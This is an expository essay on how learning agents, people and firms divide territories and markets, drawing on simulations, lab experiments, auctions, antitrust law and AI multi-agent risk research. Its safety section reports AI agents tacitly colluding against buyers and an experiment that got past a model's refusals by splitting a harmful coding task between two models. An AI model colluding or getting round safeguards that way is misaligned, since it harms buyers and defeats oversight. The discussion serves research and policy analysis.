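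The two foragers face the same difficulty. Suppose both flip coins until they land on different patches. From then on, they can both stay where they are, which creates a partition, or both swap every day, which is turn-taking. Either rule works perfectly if both follow it, and neither depends on which patch is called left. But if one forager stays and the other swaps, they land on the same patch the day after they separate and have to flip coins again. They are apart on only a third of days and earn 6.7 units each on average, less than if they had flipped coins every day.

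### Meeting a partner with a territory

In *ad hoc teamwork*, an agent joins a partner it has never met and may adapt to that partner during play. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* tested this with models that choose each action from the record of play so far, without changing their weights. The researchers trained the models on records of agents learning to cook with trained partners, then paired the models with scripted cooks, including those that stay mostly in their own part of the kitchen.

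A correct soup earned 20 points. Both main types of model averaged about zero with the territorial cooks across six familiar kitchens, and a cook that acted at random averaged about −1. The models did much better with the most capable scripted cooks, scoring 40 in four of the six kitchens. But the random cook scored 35 to 40 there, so the partner must have done most of the cooking. Scores did not generally improve over 100 episodes with the same partner. Larger models and longer records of play helped only a little.

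This is evidence that current models of this kind adapt poorly to strangers, but it is less informative about territory. People wrote the territorial cooks' rules and made some versions deliberately unhelpful. Those versions blocked narrow passages, dropped ingredients on counters without using them, or worked in the other cook's area. The published scores combine them with the other versions, so a low score could mean either that a model failed to find the free territory or that its partner wouldn't let it work there.

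### Learned collusion against a new rival

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, ran a cross-play test in a market. They trained many pairs of price-setting Q-learning algorithms that could see both firms' last prices. The pairs' profits reached between 0.70 and 0.87 on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (cartel). When the researchers forced one firm to lower its price, its rival punished it, and prices then gradually returned to their previous level.

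The researchers then stopped the learning and matched each algorithm with a rival from another run. The runs differed only in their random starts, yet profits fell to about the competitive level and stayed there. Pairs that had reached the same high price had often learned different responses to other prices. When a firm reacted in a way that would have led its training partner back to high prices, a new rival could respond differently. When the new rival also had different costs, the measure of collusion fell by 72% on average, and the profits that remained above the competitive level went mainly to the firm with lower costs.

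Simpler algorithms, which could see only their own last price, reached high profits in fewer of the markets, mainly those with higher costs, but they kept their prices high and earned almost the same profits with a new rival. They couldn't react to a rival's price, so they couldn't punish a price cut. A habit of charging high prices therefore transfers more easily to a new rival than a system of punishing price cuts. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that regulators should watch for firms that coordinate on the design of their algorithms, even if each firm trains its own.

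The study did not test market division, but the two-product market shows what could happen when firms trained apart meet. Suppose all unit costs are 50, and each firm has learned to make 50 units of one product and none of the other. If two firms from separate runs both make product A, nobody makes product B, and the combined 100 units of A lower its price to 50, so neither firm makes a profit. In their original pairs, each earned 1,250 a round.

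### What could align agents trained apart

A difference in costs can lead separate training runs to the same assignment. With costs of 40 and 50, only one assignment can last, so any two runs that produce a lasting division must divide production the same way. They may divide it differently if the costs are 49 and 50. Distance can also lead separate runs to the same assignment of patches if each forager starts near a different one.

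Visible landmarks can also break ties. In the berry world, when Köster and colleagues divided the agents into four equal groups and made one colour brighter than the others, that colour spread. Agents with similar vision would probably favour the bright colour in separate runs too. Economists call an option that stands out a *focal point*. When Thomas Schelling asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone if they hadn't arranged a place, most chose Grand Central station. Köster and colleagues note that Schelling's respondents were Yale students, who would usually have arrived by train.

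A landmark that helps agents meet can make it harder for them to split up. If two foragers are both drawn to the patch with a tall tree, they will collide. The tree identifies a patch, but to split up, the foragers also need something that distinguishes them from each other, such as who arrived first.

Shared training data and a common base model help agents make the same choice, but can hinder them when they need to make different ones. When copies of the same model in Ashery and colleagues' experiment could choose any letter of the alphabet, groups consistently settled on A because nearly every agent preferred it from the start. If each agent had to choose a different letter, that preference would make them collide. Shared knowledge helps agents divide options when it includes a rule for assigning roles, such as "Player 1 takes the first option", and the agents know who is Player 1. The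 benefit may also be limited to copies of one model, since the letters that groups preferred varied between models.

Agents that keep learning after they meet don't have to agree in advance. In the equations for the two-patch game, suppose two agents have learned to choose the left patch 99% of the time. If only one of them keeps learning, its share of days on the left falls to 1% after about 9 units of time, and they have split up. If both keep learning at the same rate, both choose the left patch less often, but they take more than 6 units to get down to 60%, and they still have to separate after that. An agent that has stopped learning can therefore speed up the division, and it keeps the patch it prefers.

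Newcomers can learn an existing convention in this way. Rachum and colleagues replaced four agents in a trained group of six with untrained ones. After training, the newcomers' dominance relationships with each other matched those of the agents they had replaced in about 80% of cases (the median across groups), compared with 50% by chance. The newcomers may have learned this just from how the two experienced agents treated them. In a ranking of six, at least one experienced agent ranks between a given pair of newcomers half of the time. If the newcomers got those pairs right and guessed the rest, they would match in 75% of cases on average.

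Two groups with established conventions are harder to reconcile. Ashery and colleagues put agents that always used a different letter into groups that had already agreed on one. These agents had to make up between 2% and 67% of the group to convert the rest, depending on the model and the letter.

The time agents need to adjust to each other may matter more than whether they can adjust at all. The pricing algorithms of Eschenbaum and colleagues recovered much of their collusion when they kept learning with the new rival. But their original training took over two million rounds on average, and adjusting also took so long that the researchers doubt firms could do it in a real market. The language models from different companies needed only a few dozen rounds to divide a market.

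## Evidence from human groups and real markets

Groups of people can also settle into a division in fewer than a hundred rounds, though how fast depends on what they can see.

### Sorting in the laboratory

Duffy and Hopkins tested their theorem about sorting on 54 students in nine groups of six. Each group played the market entry game for 100 rounds, and nobody could talk. The payoffs were the same as in the earlier six-agent example, so in a perfectly sorted group two players always enter and earn $0.20 a round more than the four who stay out.

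Earlier experiments had lasted only 20 rounds or had kept changing the market's capacity. In many of them, the average number of entrants was close to the equilibrium level, but some individuals kept switching. Playing the same game for 100 rounds gave sorting more time to appear.

Three groups played under each of three conditions. In the first, players saw only their own payoffs and didn't know that other people were involved. In the second, they knew the payoff rule and saw how many players had entered. In the third, they also saw which players, identified by number, had entered. The index in the table measures how unequally the six players shared the entries. It is 0 if all six enter equally often and 0.67 if they are perfectly sorted.

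| What players saw | Groups perfectly sorted in the last ten rounds | Average index in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | 0 of 3 | 0.62 |
| Payoff rule and number of entrants | 0 of 3 | 0.50 |
| Payoff rule and who entered | 2 of 3 | 0.65 |

When players could see who had entered, one group was perfectly sorted from round 54 to the end and another from round 85. The third was perfectly sorted only from round 63 to round 69. Groups whose players saw only their own payoffs came close to perfect sorting in the last ten rounds, when at least three of the six players in every group stayed out 90% of the time or more.

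The theorem's two learning rules don't explain why seeing who had entered helped, because neither uses that information. A likely reason is that a player who sees the same two people enter every round can expect them to enter again, while a player who sees only that two people entered can't tell whether one of them is about to leave. Each condition had only three groups, though, so the differences between conditions are uncertain.

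As the theory predicts, the number of entrants could settle before individual players had settled on entering or staying out. In one group that saw only totals, an average of 2.1 players entered per round over the last ten rounds, almost exactly the equilibrium number, but four of the six players were still switching.

In the group that sorted from round 54, three players had at first kept entering, so each earned $6.20 instead of the $8.00 they could have had by staying out. Compared with staying out, a player lost as much in ten of these rounds as they would gain in 90 rounds as one of two entrants. One of the three eventually stopped entering. Duffy and Hopkins found no other clear case of a player accepting losses to establish a place in the market.

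The groups also showed no sign of collusion. A lone entrant earns $10.20, so a group would have earned the most by taking turns as the only entrant, but no group did this.

### Roles and search areas

People can also take on different roles when they share a goal. In *Adaptive Group Coordination and Role Differentiation*, Roberts and Goldstone (2011) used a number game like the one Riedl later gave to language models. The players could not talk. In half of the games they learned only whether their total was too high or too low, and in the other half they also learned by how much.

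Pairs and groups of three needed about four to seven rounds, while groups of ten or more needed 11 or 12. In the large groups, people's reactions to the feedback became more consistent as a game went on. Some people changed their numbers a lot while others hardly changed theirs, and groups whose members differed more in this way finished sooner.

Language models without personas did not develop lasting roles in Riedl's version. Comparing them with people is not quite fair, though, because people arrive with different temperaments and so resemble the models that had personas. The differences between members of large groups grew from game to game, but the increase was clearly significant only in games where players were told how far off they were.

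In *Self-organized division of cognitive labor* (2021), Edgar Andrade-Lotero and Robert Goldstone had pairs play a repeated game in which they searched an area together but could not negotiate. Most pairs finished with an efficient split. In their model of the game, players are biased towards a few splits. Unlike Schelling's focal points, these splits don't stand out at the start and become established only as the game goes on.

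In *Searching with and against each other*, Niehorster, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018) tracked the eye movements of people looking for one upright pattern among 25 on a screen. Participants wore headphones and were not allowed to speak. In the paired conditions, a red outline showed each person which cell the other was looking at.

When both partners earned points for a correct answer, pairs took a median of 2.84 seconds, compared with 5.80 seconds for people searching alone. To check how much of this difference came from coordination, the researchers combined the records of people who had searched alone into simulated pairs whose members couldn't see each other. The simulated pairs took 0.94 seconds longer than the real pairs, and their members more often looked at cells their partner had already checked.

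When only the person who answered earned the points, partners overlapped more than cooperating pairs but less than the simulated pairs. Even a competitor has a reason to avoid cells a rival has already checked, because the target is probably elsewhere. But one who searches only half the screen gives up the chance to find the target first in the other half.

These pairs had very precise, almost instantly updated information about each other, so they could divide the screen within seconds and had little need to learn a convention. People followed more predictable paths when cooperating than when competing, but the same was true of people searching alone, so a regular path is not evidence of a lasting territory.

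### A shared field that silent groups emptied

Silent groups did much worse at sharing a field than in the entry game. A player who joins a crowded market immediately loses money, while a person who harvests in someone else's part of a field immediately gains.

In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008) had 33 groups of five students share an on-screen field of 1,000 cells. Students earned one cent for each token they collected. New tokens were more likely to appear near existing ones, as with the apples in the orchard game. The students could see each other's positions but could not communicate.

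All 33 groups emptied the field in the first round, after 82 seconds on average, and then watched an empty screen for about three minutes. Each student collected about 180 tokens, compared with the roughly 540 that a patient group could have collected.

In the second round, 18 groups played with property lines that gave each student a fifth of the field. The researchers imposed the lines on nine groups, and the other nine voted for them. Students could still take tokens from each other's plots, but the computer caught them 10% of the time and fined them 5 tokens the first time, 10 the second and 15 after that.

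| Second round | Tokens per student | Time until the field was empty |
|---|---|---|
| Lines imposed | 289 | 319 seconds |
| Lines chosen by vote | 278 | 290 seconds |
| Lines rejected by vote | 178 | 86 seconds |

Stealing gained a student tokens on average until the student had been caught once. A student who cared only about tokens would therefore have stopped after stealing about ten. Students stole about 16 on average, although 30% never stole. Most thefts took place just across a border, and students stole more when a neighbour's plot was fuller than their own.

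In the third round, the researchers removed the lines and the fines. The field then lasted 138 seconds in groups that had voted for lines and 93 seconds in groups where lines had been imposed. A few minutes of experience with separate plots had some effect, but far less than enforcement.

In *TURFS in the lab*, Janssen and Ostrom (2008) used the same kind of field and let some groups talk face to face between rounds. With no property lines in place, these groups informally agreed to divide the space and harvest more slowly, whereas groups that could not talk used up the tokens quickly. People who had taken part in an earlier experiment with private plots tended to copy that system. Newcomers needed an extra round to do as well but invented a wider variety of rules.

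### Lobster territories in Maine

Lobster fishers in Maine have divided the coast into territories without any law requiring it, though they can talk to each other and also use force. *Capturing the Commons* explains that a newcomer needs more than a state licence to start fishing. The group that fishes from a particular harbor, known as a "gang", must also accept the newcomer, who may then fish only in its territory. If outsiders repeatedly cross a boundary, someone secretly destroys their gear. The state did not recognize these territories, and the sabotage was illegal.

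This is exclusion rather than avoidance. Something like the removal test for simulated agents happened on this coast when the people of an island moved to the mainland and a harbor gang took over the island's fishing territory. Elsewhere, intruders tried to enter occupied grounds, so crowding alone was not keeping them out.

New territories formed when larger boats allowed people to fish farther offshore. Fishers who discovered a productive spot occupied it for long periods and later began to defend it against others. According to *Capturing the Commons*, the original territories probably formed in much the same way in the 19th century. This resembles the convention in which an owner stays and an intruder leaves, except that fighting risks lost traps rather than injuries. But groups could dispute who the owner was, and people in boundary conflicts described "traditional" borders that gave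 them more of the good fishing grounds.

Acheson and Gardner (2005), in *Spatial Strategies and Territoriality in the Maine Lobster Industry*, identify three stages in how the fishery's territorial system changed over the past century and explain them as Nash equilibria of a game in which fishers decide whether to invade or defend. *Strategies, Conflict, and the Emergence of Territoriality* (2004), on the same fishery, emphasizes that groups of fishers made these decisions and that many factors influenced them. A model fitted to a known history can show that self-interest is enough to explain the territories, but not that custom and loyalty to a harbor were unimportant.

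Some fishers later persuaded the state to take over enforcement. Swans Island obtained a special conservation zone in 1984 and Monhegan obtained one in 1995. The islanders accepted stricter rules on their own fishing, and in return state wardens kept out boats from other harbors. These disputes were mainly about who could catch the lobsters, and conservation was a secondary concern.

### The German spectrum auction of 1999

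On October 28, 1999, Germany auctioned ten blocks of radio frequencies to the country's four mobile phone companies. Observers expected the bidding to last for days, but there were bids in only two rounds. Grimm, Riedel and Wolfstetter (2001), in *Low Price Equilibrium in Multi-Unit Auctions*, reconstruct what happened, with bids in millions of German marks:

| Round | Blocks 1 to 5 (each) | Blocks 6 to 9 (each) | Block 10 |
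|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mannesmann, 36.36 | Mannesmann, 40.00 | Mannesmann, 56.00 |
| 2 | T-Mobil, 40.01 | Mannesmann, 40.00 | Mannesmann, 56.00 |
| 3 | No new bids | No new bids | No new bids |

Block 10 was 1.4 times as large as the others, so both companies paid about 40 million marks per unit of bandwidth. The state received about 416 million marks in total, 40 times the minimum, but the minimum was only nominal.

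#### Why neither company wanted a sixth block

Many economists saw the result as collusion, but Grimm and colleagues argue that the companies could have reached it by each pursuing its own interest. Mannesmann and T-Mobil each had about 40% of the mobile phone market and a similar need for more capacity. In the model, each additional block is worth less to a company than the one before.

Suppose a fifth block is worth 60 million marks to each company and a sixth is worth 50 million. If Mannesmann bids for a sixth, T-Mobil is willing to pay up to 60 million to keep its fifth. Mannesmann would have to pay more than the block is worth to it to win, so it would end up with five blocks anyway and its bidding would only raise the price.

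The auction's *activity rule* made it easier to stop early. A company that bid on fewer blocks in one round couldn't return to a higher number later, so by going down to five it showed it would not ask for more. In a simplified version of the auction, Grimm and colleagues prove that an equal split at the lowest price is the only equilibrium in which players make no empty threats and allow for small mistakes. Unlike the division between firms with costs of 40 and 50, this split doesn't depend on punishment in later auctions.

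The proof assumes two bidders who place the same values on the blocks and know this about each other. The model leaves out the two smaller companies, E-Plus and Viag Interkom, which already had spare capacity and soon dropped out. Grimm and colleagues had advised one of the bidders in the auction.

#### The bids as messages

The model explains why a split would hold once the companies had found it, but the bids probably helped them find it. A new bid had to exceed the old one by a minimum percentage, which T-Mobil's bid suggests was 10%. Adding 10% to 36.36 gives 40.00, the price Mannesmann had offered for blocks 6 to 9. Mannesmann's odd opening price therefore indicated which five blocks T-Mobil could take and what it would pay for them.

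Even Grimm and colleagues, who reject the charge of collusion, write that Mannesmann used its opening bid to coordinate the division and signal how it and T-Mobil should play. The economist Paul Klemperer reports that a T-Mobil manager denied any agreement but described the bid as a clear offer. The auction is therefore better evidence that rivals can communicate through bids alone, and poor evidence that they can divide a market without communicating.

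The following year, the two companies kept bidding for extra capacity to try to push out a possible new competitor, according to *A stylized model of the German UMTS auction*. The seventh bidder dropped out at about 5 billion euros per licence, but the final price was above 8 billion. The 1999 split does not seem to have created a lasting habit of restraint between the two companies.

### Three explanations for the same map

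The auction left a complete record of bids. In most industries, outsiders see only who sells where and perhaps what buyers pay, and several explanations can fit the same division of territory.

Consider the two towns from the earlier example, each with one seller. The division could come from costs, history or collusion:

| Explanation | Assumptions | Price in each town | What firm 1 does if its home customers disappear |
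|---|---|---|---|
| Costs | Each unit costs 40 to make and 35 to ship to the other town | 70 | Stays out of town 2 |
| History | Each unit costs 50, and serving a town has a fixed cost of 600 per round | 75 | Stays out of town 2 |
| Collusion | Each unit costs 50, with no other costs | 75 | Enters town 2 |

In the second case, a town can support only one seller. Two competing firms would each earn 556 before paying the fixed cost of 600, so whichever firm came first keeps the town. It charges the same price as a cartel would, and nobody could tell the two apart even with complete records of sales and prices.

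The last column shows what could distinguish collusion from costs or history as the reason firm 1 stays out of town 2. Under collusion, firm 1 stays out because it fears losing profits at home. Once it has no home customers, that risk is gone, and it gains 313 by entering, then 556 in every later round. If costs or history kept it out, entry would still lose money.

Firm 2's disappearance would be much less informative, because firm 1 could then profitably take over town 2 in all three cases, even if shipping cost it 35 a unit. The removal test can show that a rival's presence matters, but not whether collusion is the reason.

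### Airlines that meet on many routes

Researchers can rarely take away a firm's home market, so they compare markets where rivals have more or less to lose elsewhere. Airlines are a common subject because the same few companies compete on many routes.

In *Living by the "Golden Rule"* (1994), the economists William Evans and Ioannis Kessides studied the 1,000 largest US airline routes from 1984 to 1988. Fares were higher on routes where the competing airlines also met on many other routes. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of this contact raised fares by about 5%. They compared fares within the same routes and airlines over time, so permanent differences between routes don't explain the result. But airlines choose where to fly, and a change in demand or costs could affect both their routes and their fares.

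In *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* (2014), Federico Ciliberto and Jonathan Williams addressed this problem by using airlines' access to airport gates to isolate differences in contact. Gate access limits where an airline can fly and is slow to change. Airlines with little contact hardly cooperated on fares, while those with a great deal coordinated almost perfectly. More contact affected cooperation only between airlines that had little or moderate contact to begin with. These estimates depend on a model of how passengers choose flights, because researchers can't observe cooperation directly.

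Both studies support the idea that firms compete less aggressively when they meet in many markets. But they measure fares on routes that the airlines share, so they don't show that airlines stay off each other's routes. The airlines may also have had ways to communicate. In 1992, the U.S. Department of Justice sued eight of them, alleging that they had negotiated fares through a shared system for publishing prices. The case ended in settlements.

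### Pricing algorithms in use

The best-known field studies of pricing algorithms are about prices, and none documents deployed learning algorithms dividing areas, products or customers. The examples of algorithms doing so in the earlier sections all come from simulations.

Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark and two colleagues studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, first released in 2020. They didn't know which stations used pricing software, so they looked for sudden shifts in behaviour, such as much more frequent price changes. Profit margins rose by about 9% on average at stations that seemed to have adopted the software, but only if they had competitors nearby. In areas with two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted it and rose by 28% if both did.

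The increase began about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which is consistent with the algorithms slowly learning not to undercut each other. But the researchers could not inspect the software, and some of it may have followed rules that people wrote. A petrol station can't move into a rival's area, so there is little chance of seeing a territorial division in this market.

Algorithms can raise prices in other ways too. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found signs of coordinated rents among American landlords who used pricing software. But many of those landlords used the same company's software, so they were not independent learners. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay studied online shops that sold allergy medicines and changed their prices at different speeds. The faster shops charged less. In Brown and MacKay's model, slower rivals expect to be undercut, so they have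 less reason to lower their own prices, and everyone's prices can be higher without collusion.

To check whether algorithms divide real markets, researchers would need records of what each algorithm could have sold and where, including the products it didn't sell and the customers it didn't serve. Prices and completed sales don't show whether an algorithm tried selling in a rival's market and stopped, or never tried.

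## Judging a division: efficient, collusive or unsafe

Better records could show that algorithms had divided a market, but not whether anyone should object. That depends on what the division costs, who pays and what keeps it in place. Four questions cover most of this:

1. Do the agents produce more in total than they would if each pursued its own reward without holding back?
2. Who bears the cost?
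3. Would an agent gain by breaking the pattern alone, and would the others punish it?
4. Does the division survive a change of partners or conditions?

Three cases from earlier sections lead to very different judgments. In the first, two cooks specialized when they made three-onion soup in a large kitchen. In the second, one agent with a beam keeps eleven others out of its area of an orchard. In the third, two firms with unit costs of 40 and 50 each sell only the product they make more cheaply.

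| | Kitchen team | Defended orchard | Two firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| More in total? | Probably not, since two generalists could do better | Probably, within the territory | No, total surplus falls by 89 per product and round |
| Who bears the cost? | Both cooks equally | The eleven agents outside | Buyers, who lose 444 |
| Does breaking it alone pay? | No, both cooks lose soups | Yes, until the owner tags the intruder | Yes, by 200 in the first round, unless the rival retaliates |
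| Does it survive changes? | Only if a new partner has learned the other role | Probably not without the beam | Possibly, since different models also divide markets |

Several of these answers are predictions. For example, nobody has removed the owner of the orchard territory or forced one of the firms to return to the product it had left.

A division can raise total output and still be bad for most of those it affects. The orchard's owner lets the apples grow back, where a crowd would have eaten them all, but it eats most of them itself. If the firms' costs are 40 and 60 instead of 40 and 50, their division raises total surplus by 78, but buyers lose 211.

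Punishment doesn't prove that a division is harmful either. Students who shared a field of tokens made it last more than three times as long when a computer fined them for stealing from each other's plots. The cooks don't punish anyone, but their division probably reduces the number of soups they make.

Whether a division should survive a change of partners depends on what the agents are for. The owner of a team of rescue robots would want them to keep covering separate areas after one is replaced, but a buyer would want two sellers to stop dividing the market after one is replaced.

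### Agreed division in American law

For a U.S. court, the main question is whether the firms agreed to the division. The Federal Trade Commission states that plain agreements among competitors to divide territories or customers are "almost always illegal". Individuals can go to prison for up to ten years and be fined up to $1 million. Companies can be fined up to $100 million, or twice the gain or loss from the offence. In one case, two chemical companies had agreed that one would stay out of North America if the other stayed out of Japan.

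Such agreements are usually illegal *per se*, meaning that a court doesn't ask whether a particular agreement did harm. *Issues Related To Nonprice Agreements* cites *United States v. Topco Associates*, in which the Supreme Court refused to consider the defendant's argument that its division of territories had helped competition. The firms with costs of 40 and 60 would therefore break the law if they agreed to their division, even though it raises total surplus. Firms that divided the market without an agreement would generally be within the law, even with costs of 40 and 50.

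### Bell Atlantic v. Twombly

The leading case on firms that stay out of each other's territories is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. Twombly* (2007). When AT&T gave up its local telephone business in 1984, regional companies took it over, each with a monopoly in its own area. In 1996, Congress ended these monopolies and required the companies to let competitors use their networks. Some people hoped the regional companies, which had the most experience, would compete in each other's areas, but they hardly did.

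William Twombly and Lawrence Marcus sued on behalf of local telephone and internet customers. They alleged that the companies had agreed to keep new competitors out and to stay out of each other's territories. In their complaint, they cited attractive business that the companies had passed up in neighbouring areas. They also quoted Richard Notebaert, the head of one of the companies, as saying that competing in another company's territory might bring in "a quick dollar" but would not be right.

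The Court held, by seven votes to two, that the case should not go ahead. A complaint has to include facts that suggest an agreement, and behaviour that would make just as much sense without one is not enough. The Court thought there was an obvious innocent explanation: the companies had always been monopolists and were "sitting tight, expecting their neighbors to do the same thing". The complaint itself described how difficult the regional companies made things for anyone who used their networks, so entering a neighbour's area may not have been very profitable. The Court also worried that the cost of searching their records would push defendants to settle weak cases.

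Justice John Paul Stevens, in a dissent that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg mostly joined, agreed with the majority that the companies' conduct was "perfectly lawful" if they had acted independently and illegal if they had agreed to it. But he thought the companies should at least have had to answer the accusation, for example by having Notebaert testify under oath.

The Court never decided whether the companies had agreed, and its innocent explanation is also consistent with tacit collusion. Evidence that entry would have been profitable would make an agreement more plausible. The Court noted that in an industry with low barriers to entry and no history of regulation, such a division could well indicate an agreement. But firms that fear retaliation also pass up profitable entry without agreeing to.

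If two companies' language models divided a market and nobody at either company discussed it, the companies would probably be in much the same position as the telephone companies in *Twombly*. This is an inference, because *Twombly* was about decisions made by people.

### The European position

European Union law prohibits agreements to share markets and *concerted practices*, in which firms knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. But it allows a firm to adapt independently to what its rivals do.

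The Eturas case, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in 2016, shows that very little contact can be enough for collusion. The administrator of an online booking system sent travel agencies a message about a cap on discounts and built the cap into the software. According to Mondaq's *Europe steps up antitrust enforcement against algorithmic pricing*, agencies that knew of the cap could be liable unless they publicly distanced themselves from it or reported it to the authorities. The same reasoning would presumably apply if a shared system announced that it would assign each agency its own region, but it would not obviously apply if two separate systems learned to avoid each other's regions.

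The main recent European case about market division involved an ordinary cartel. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that in June 2025 the European Commission fined the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for allocating geographic markets between them, exchanging sensitive information and agreeing not to poach each other's employees.

The authorities' recent work on algorithms is mostly about prices:

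- In its 2025 Amazon case, Germany's competition authority criticized mechanisms that influenced the prices of independent sellers, according to Freshfields' *EU steps up on algorithmic pricing cartels*.
- In March 2026, the EU's antitrust department warned that it had a "large-scale exercise underway" to find suspicious pricing algorithms, as Baker McKenzie's *Global antitrust enforcement priorities* notes. An EU official told a conference that the exercise had already turned up some red flags, MLex reported. The official added that enforcers don't have to prove an agreement if they can show a concerted practice or an exchange of sensitive information.
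- In the same month, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority published guidance for businesses that use pricing algorithms, which Paul, Weiss' *Practical Tips for Businesses* describes.

None of these steps changes the rules on market division. The existing ban covers any division that companies agree on or knowingly coordinate, whatever software they use. But a search for odd prices could miss two algorithms that each charge a steady price in separate territories. MLex's *AI agents need close antitrust attention, EU's chief competition economist says* reports that Emanuele Tarantino, the Commission's chief competition economist, said AI agents colluding on their own initiative require "serious reflections". This suggests European officials don't regard the question as settled.

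### Should firms be liable for outcomes nobody agreed on?

Long before there were learning algorithms, American lawyers argued about whether the main U.S. law against cartels should apply to firms that knowingly act in parallel. The law firm Faegre Drinker summarizes the positions of two law professors. Donald Turner thought the law should generally not apply without additional evidence of an agreement. Richard Posner thought that in principle it should, because such conduct can produce the same economic results as a cartel.

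The best argument for Posner's side is that buyers lose 444 per product and round whether the firms agreed to divide the market or never spoke. If software can reach that outcome without an agreement, a law that requires one won't cover it. Companies also don't need to ask their agents to collude. Jain and Kiran expect them to give harmless-sounding instructions such as "maximize revenue", and in their small experiment, neutral wording about efficiency produced the faster split.

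Software also weakens one of the traditional objections, that a court can't tell what a firm would have done if its rival had entered. Investigators can copy a program, force its rival to enter and see how the program responds, which they can't do with a human manager.

The best argument for Turner's side is that firms may have no sensible rule to follow. A ban on staying out of a rival's market would amount to a duty to enter it, and the Supreme Court pointed out in *Twombly* that no firm enters every market that looks profitable to an outsider. Forced entry can also be wasteful, as it would be for the firms with costs of 40 and 60. A company may also be unable to predict what its learning software will do, so the threat of a fine may only make it avoid such software.

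A narrower rule could prohibit software that punishes a rival for entering a market. Firms could comply without entering any market themselves, and investigators could test for violations. But the rule would miss divisions sustained by habit or faulty learning, such as the one between the advertisers who each stopped bidding on the other's keyword. So far, the case for a new rule on division rests on simulations, which is a good reason to develop the tests first.

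### Safety concerns and the evidence for them

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways in which AI agents can fail as a group. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two cooks both fetch onions and nobody serves. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate where cooperation would help them all. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people want them to compete. As of February 2025, most of the risks the paper discusses had not yet emerged, and research on collusion was largely speculative or limited to simple settings.

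Agents trained apart may have learned role assignments that don't fit together, leaving some roles uncovered. If four agents from different training runs have each learned one of four roles at random, they cover all four only 9% of the time.

Hammond and colleagues ran a related experiment with two versions of GPT-3.5 that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one on American rules, which say to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which say to pull over to the left. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experiment shows how often agents can fail when their conventions conflict, but not how common such conflicts are, because the researchers chose rules that conflict.

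Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents can also be better at pursuing goals that clash with what people want.

Dividing tasks can leave agents dependent on one specialist. In the kitchen where cooks had to pass ingredients across a counter, neither could deliver any soup alone, which is direct evidence of dependence, though from a small test.

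Larger teams of specialists could be more fragile still. If a product needs ten specialists, and each is independently out of action on 1% of days, production stops on almost 10% of days. Ten generalists who are absent equally often, but can each make the whole product, would lose only 1% of their output on average.

If all ten agents run on the same model and fail together, both teams stop on 1% of days and the generalists lose their advantage. Hammond and colleagues warn about such shared failures because a few models may come to power most AI agents. Spare agents are therefore a poor backup if they have the same weakness as the specialist they replace.

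The agent that held part of the orchard learned to keep others away, but it was the only one with a weapon. Hammond and colleagues argue that something similar could happen with real resources, though their scenarios are hypothetical. Companies' agents might shut everyone but a few powerful users out of a shared resource. In a milder example, an AI assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town and let its user cancel all but one later.

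Leaving a resource open to everyone can also go badly. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which 15 language models managed shared fisheries, pastures and pollution. Even the most advanced models avoided a collapse only 54% of the time. A fair assessment would therefore compare excluding some agents with the likely alternative, which may be a collapse that leaves nothing for anyone.

An early lead can turn into lasting control, known as first-mover lock-in, but the simulations suggest that this depends on the environment. In the orchard with walls, the early leader stayed ahead only when one region was richer than the rest. Groups can also get stuck without anyone gaining, as when agents that all preferred red berries kept living in a world of yellow ones. How long a lead would last among deployed AI agents is unknown, since developers can replace or retrain them.

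**Harm from agents that each pass tests alone.** Hammond and colleagues criticize developers for testing AI systems in isolation. Their clearest evidence that this can miss something is an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024) that combined a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that has fewer restrictions. Each part of a harmful task went to the model that could and would do it. When asked for code with security holes, the combination succeeded 43% of the time and single models less than 3%.

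This division of labour was not spontaneous, because a person or program had to split up the task. But it shows that tests of single agents can be misleading. The same is true in markets, where a firm's agent tested alone may just make 60 units of the product it makes cheaply, which would not look suspicious.

### Telling useful cooperation from harmful collusion

Anyone who wants to prevent harmful divisions has to avoid breaking up useful ones. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, call this the *boundary problem*. Agents may behave alike because they learned from similar data or face the same conditions, without responding to each other.

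A harmful division is hardest to tell from an efficient one when there is no benchmark. An economist can calculate what competition would look like between two firms with known costs and demand, but nobody may know how much specialization to expect among a hundred software agents that share a company's computers and budget. Idowu and colleagues conclude that each field may need its own benchmark. Without one, a regulator could penalize efficient specialists, or accept a cartel as normal because the market has always looked that way.

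Those affected by a division may also disagree about how to classify it. Firms with costs of 40 and 60 could honestly call their division a more efficient use of resources, while buyers could honestly call it a price rise. More data would not settle the disagreement, because it is about whose losses should count.

### Remedies

Idowu and colleagues compare many ways of preventing collusion among people and suggest equivalents for AI agents. Theirs is a conceptual study, so most of the equivalents are proposals without experimental tests. The remedies for a harmful division differ mainly in what they change:

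| What changes | Example | Most useful when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Fines for concentration | Agents stay apart because it pays | Efficient specialists may pay too |
| Visibility | Logs and forced deviations | Nobody knows why agents stay apart | Finding a problem doesn't end it |
| Training partners | Regular changes of partner | The split rests on habit | Useful conventions break as well |
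| Market design | Sealed bids, easier entry | Rivals signal or entry is costly | Limits on information can also hamper useful cooperation |

#### Incentives

Enforced fines have the best experimental support. In the experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, fines sharply reduced division, while a written ban made little difference. But the fines would also have penalized firms that specialized only because of their costs.

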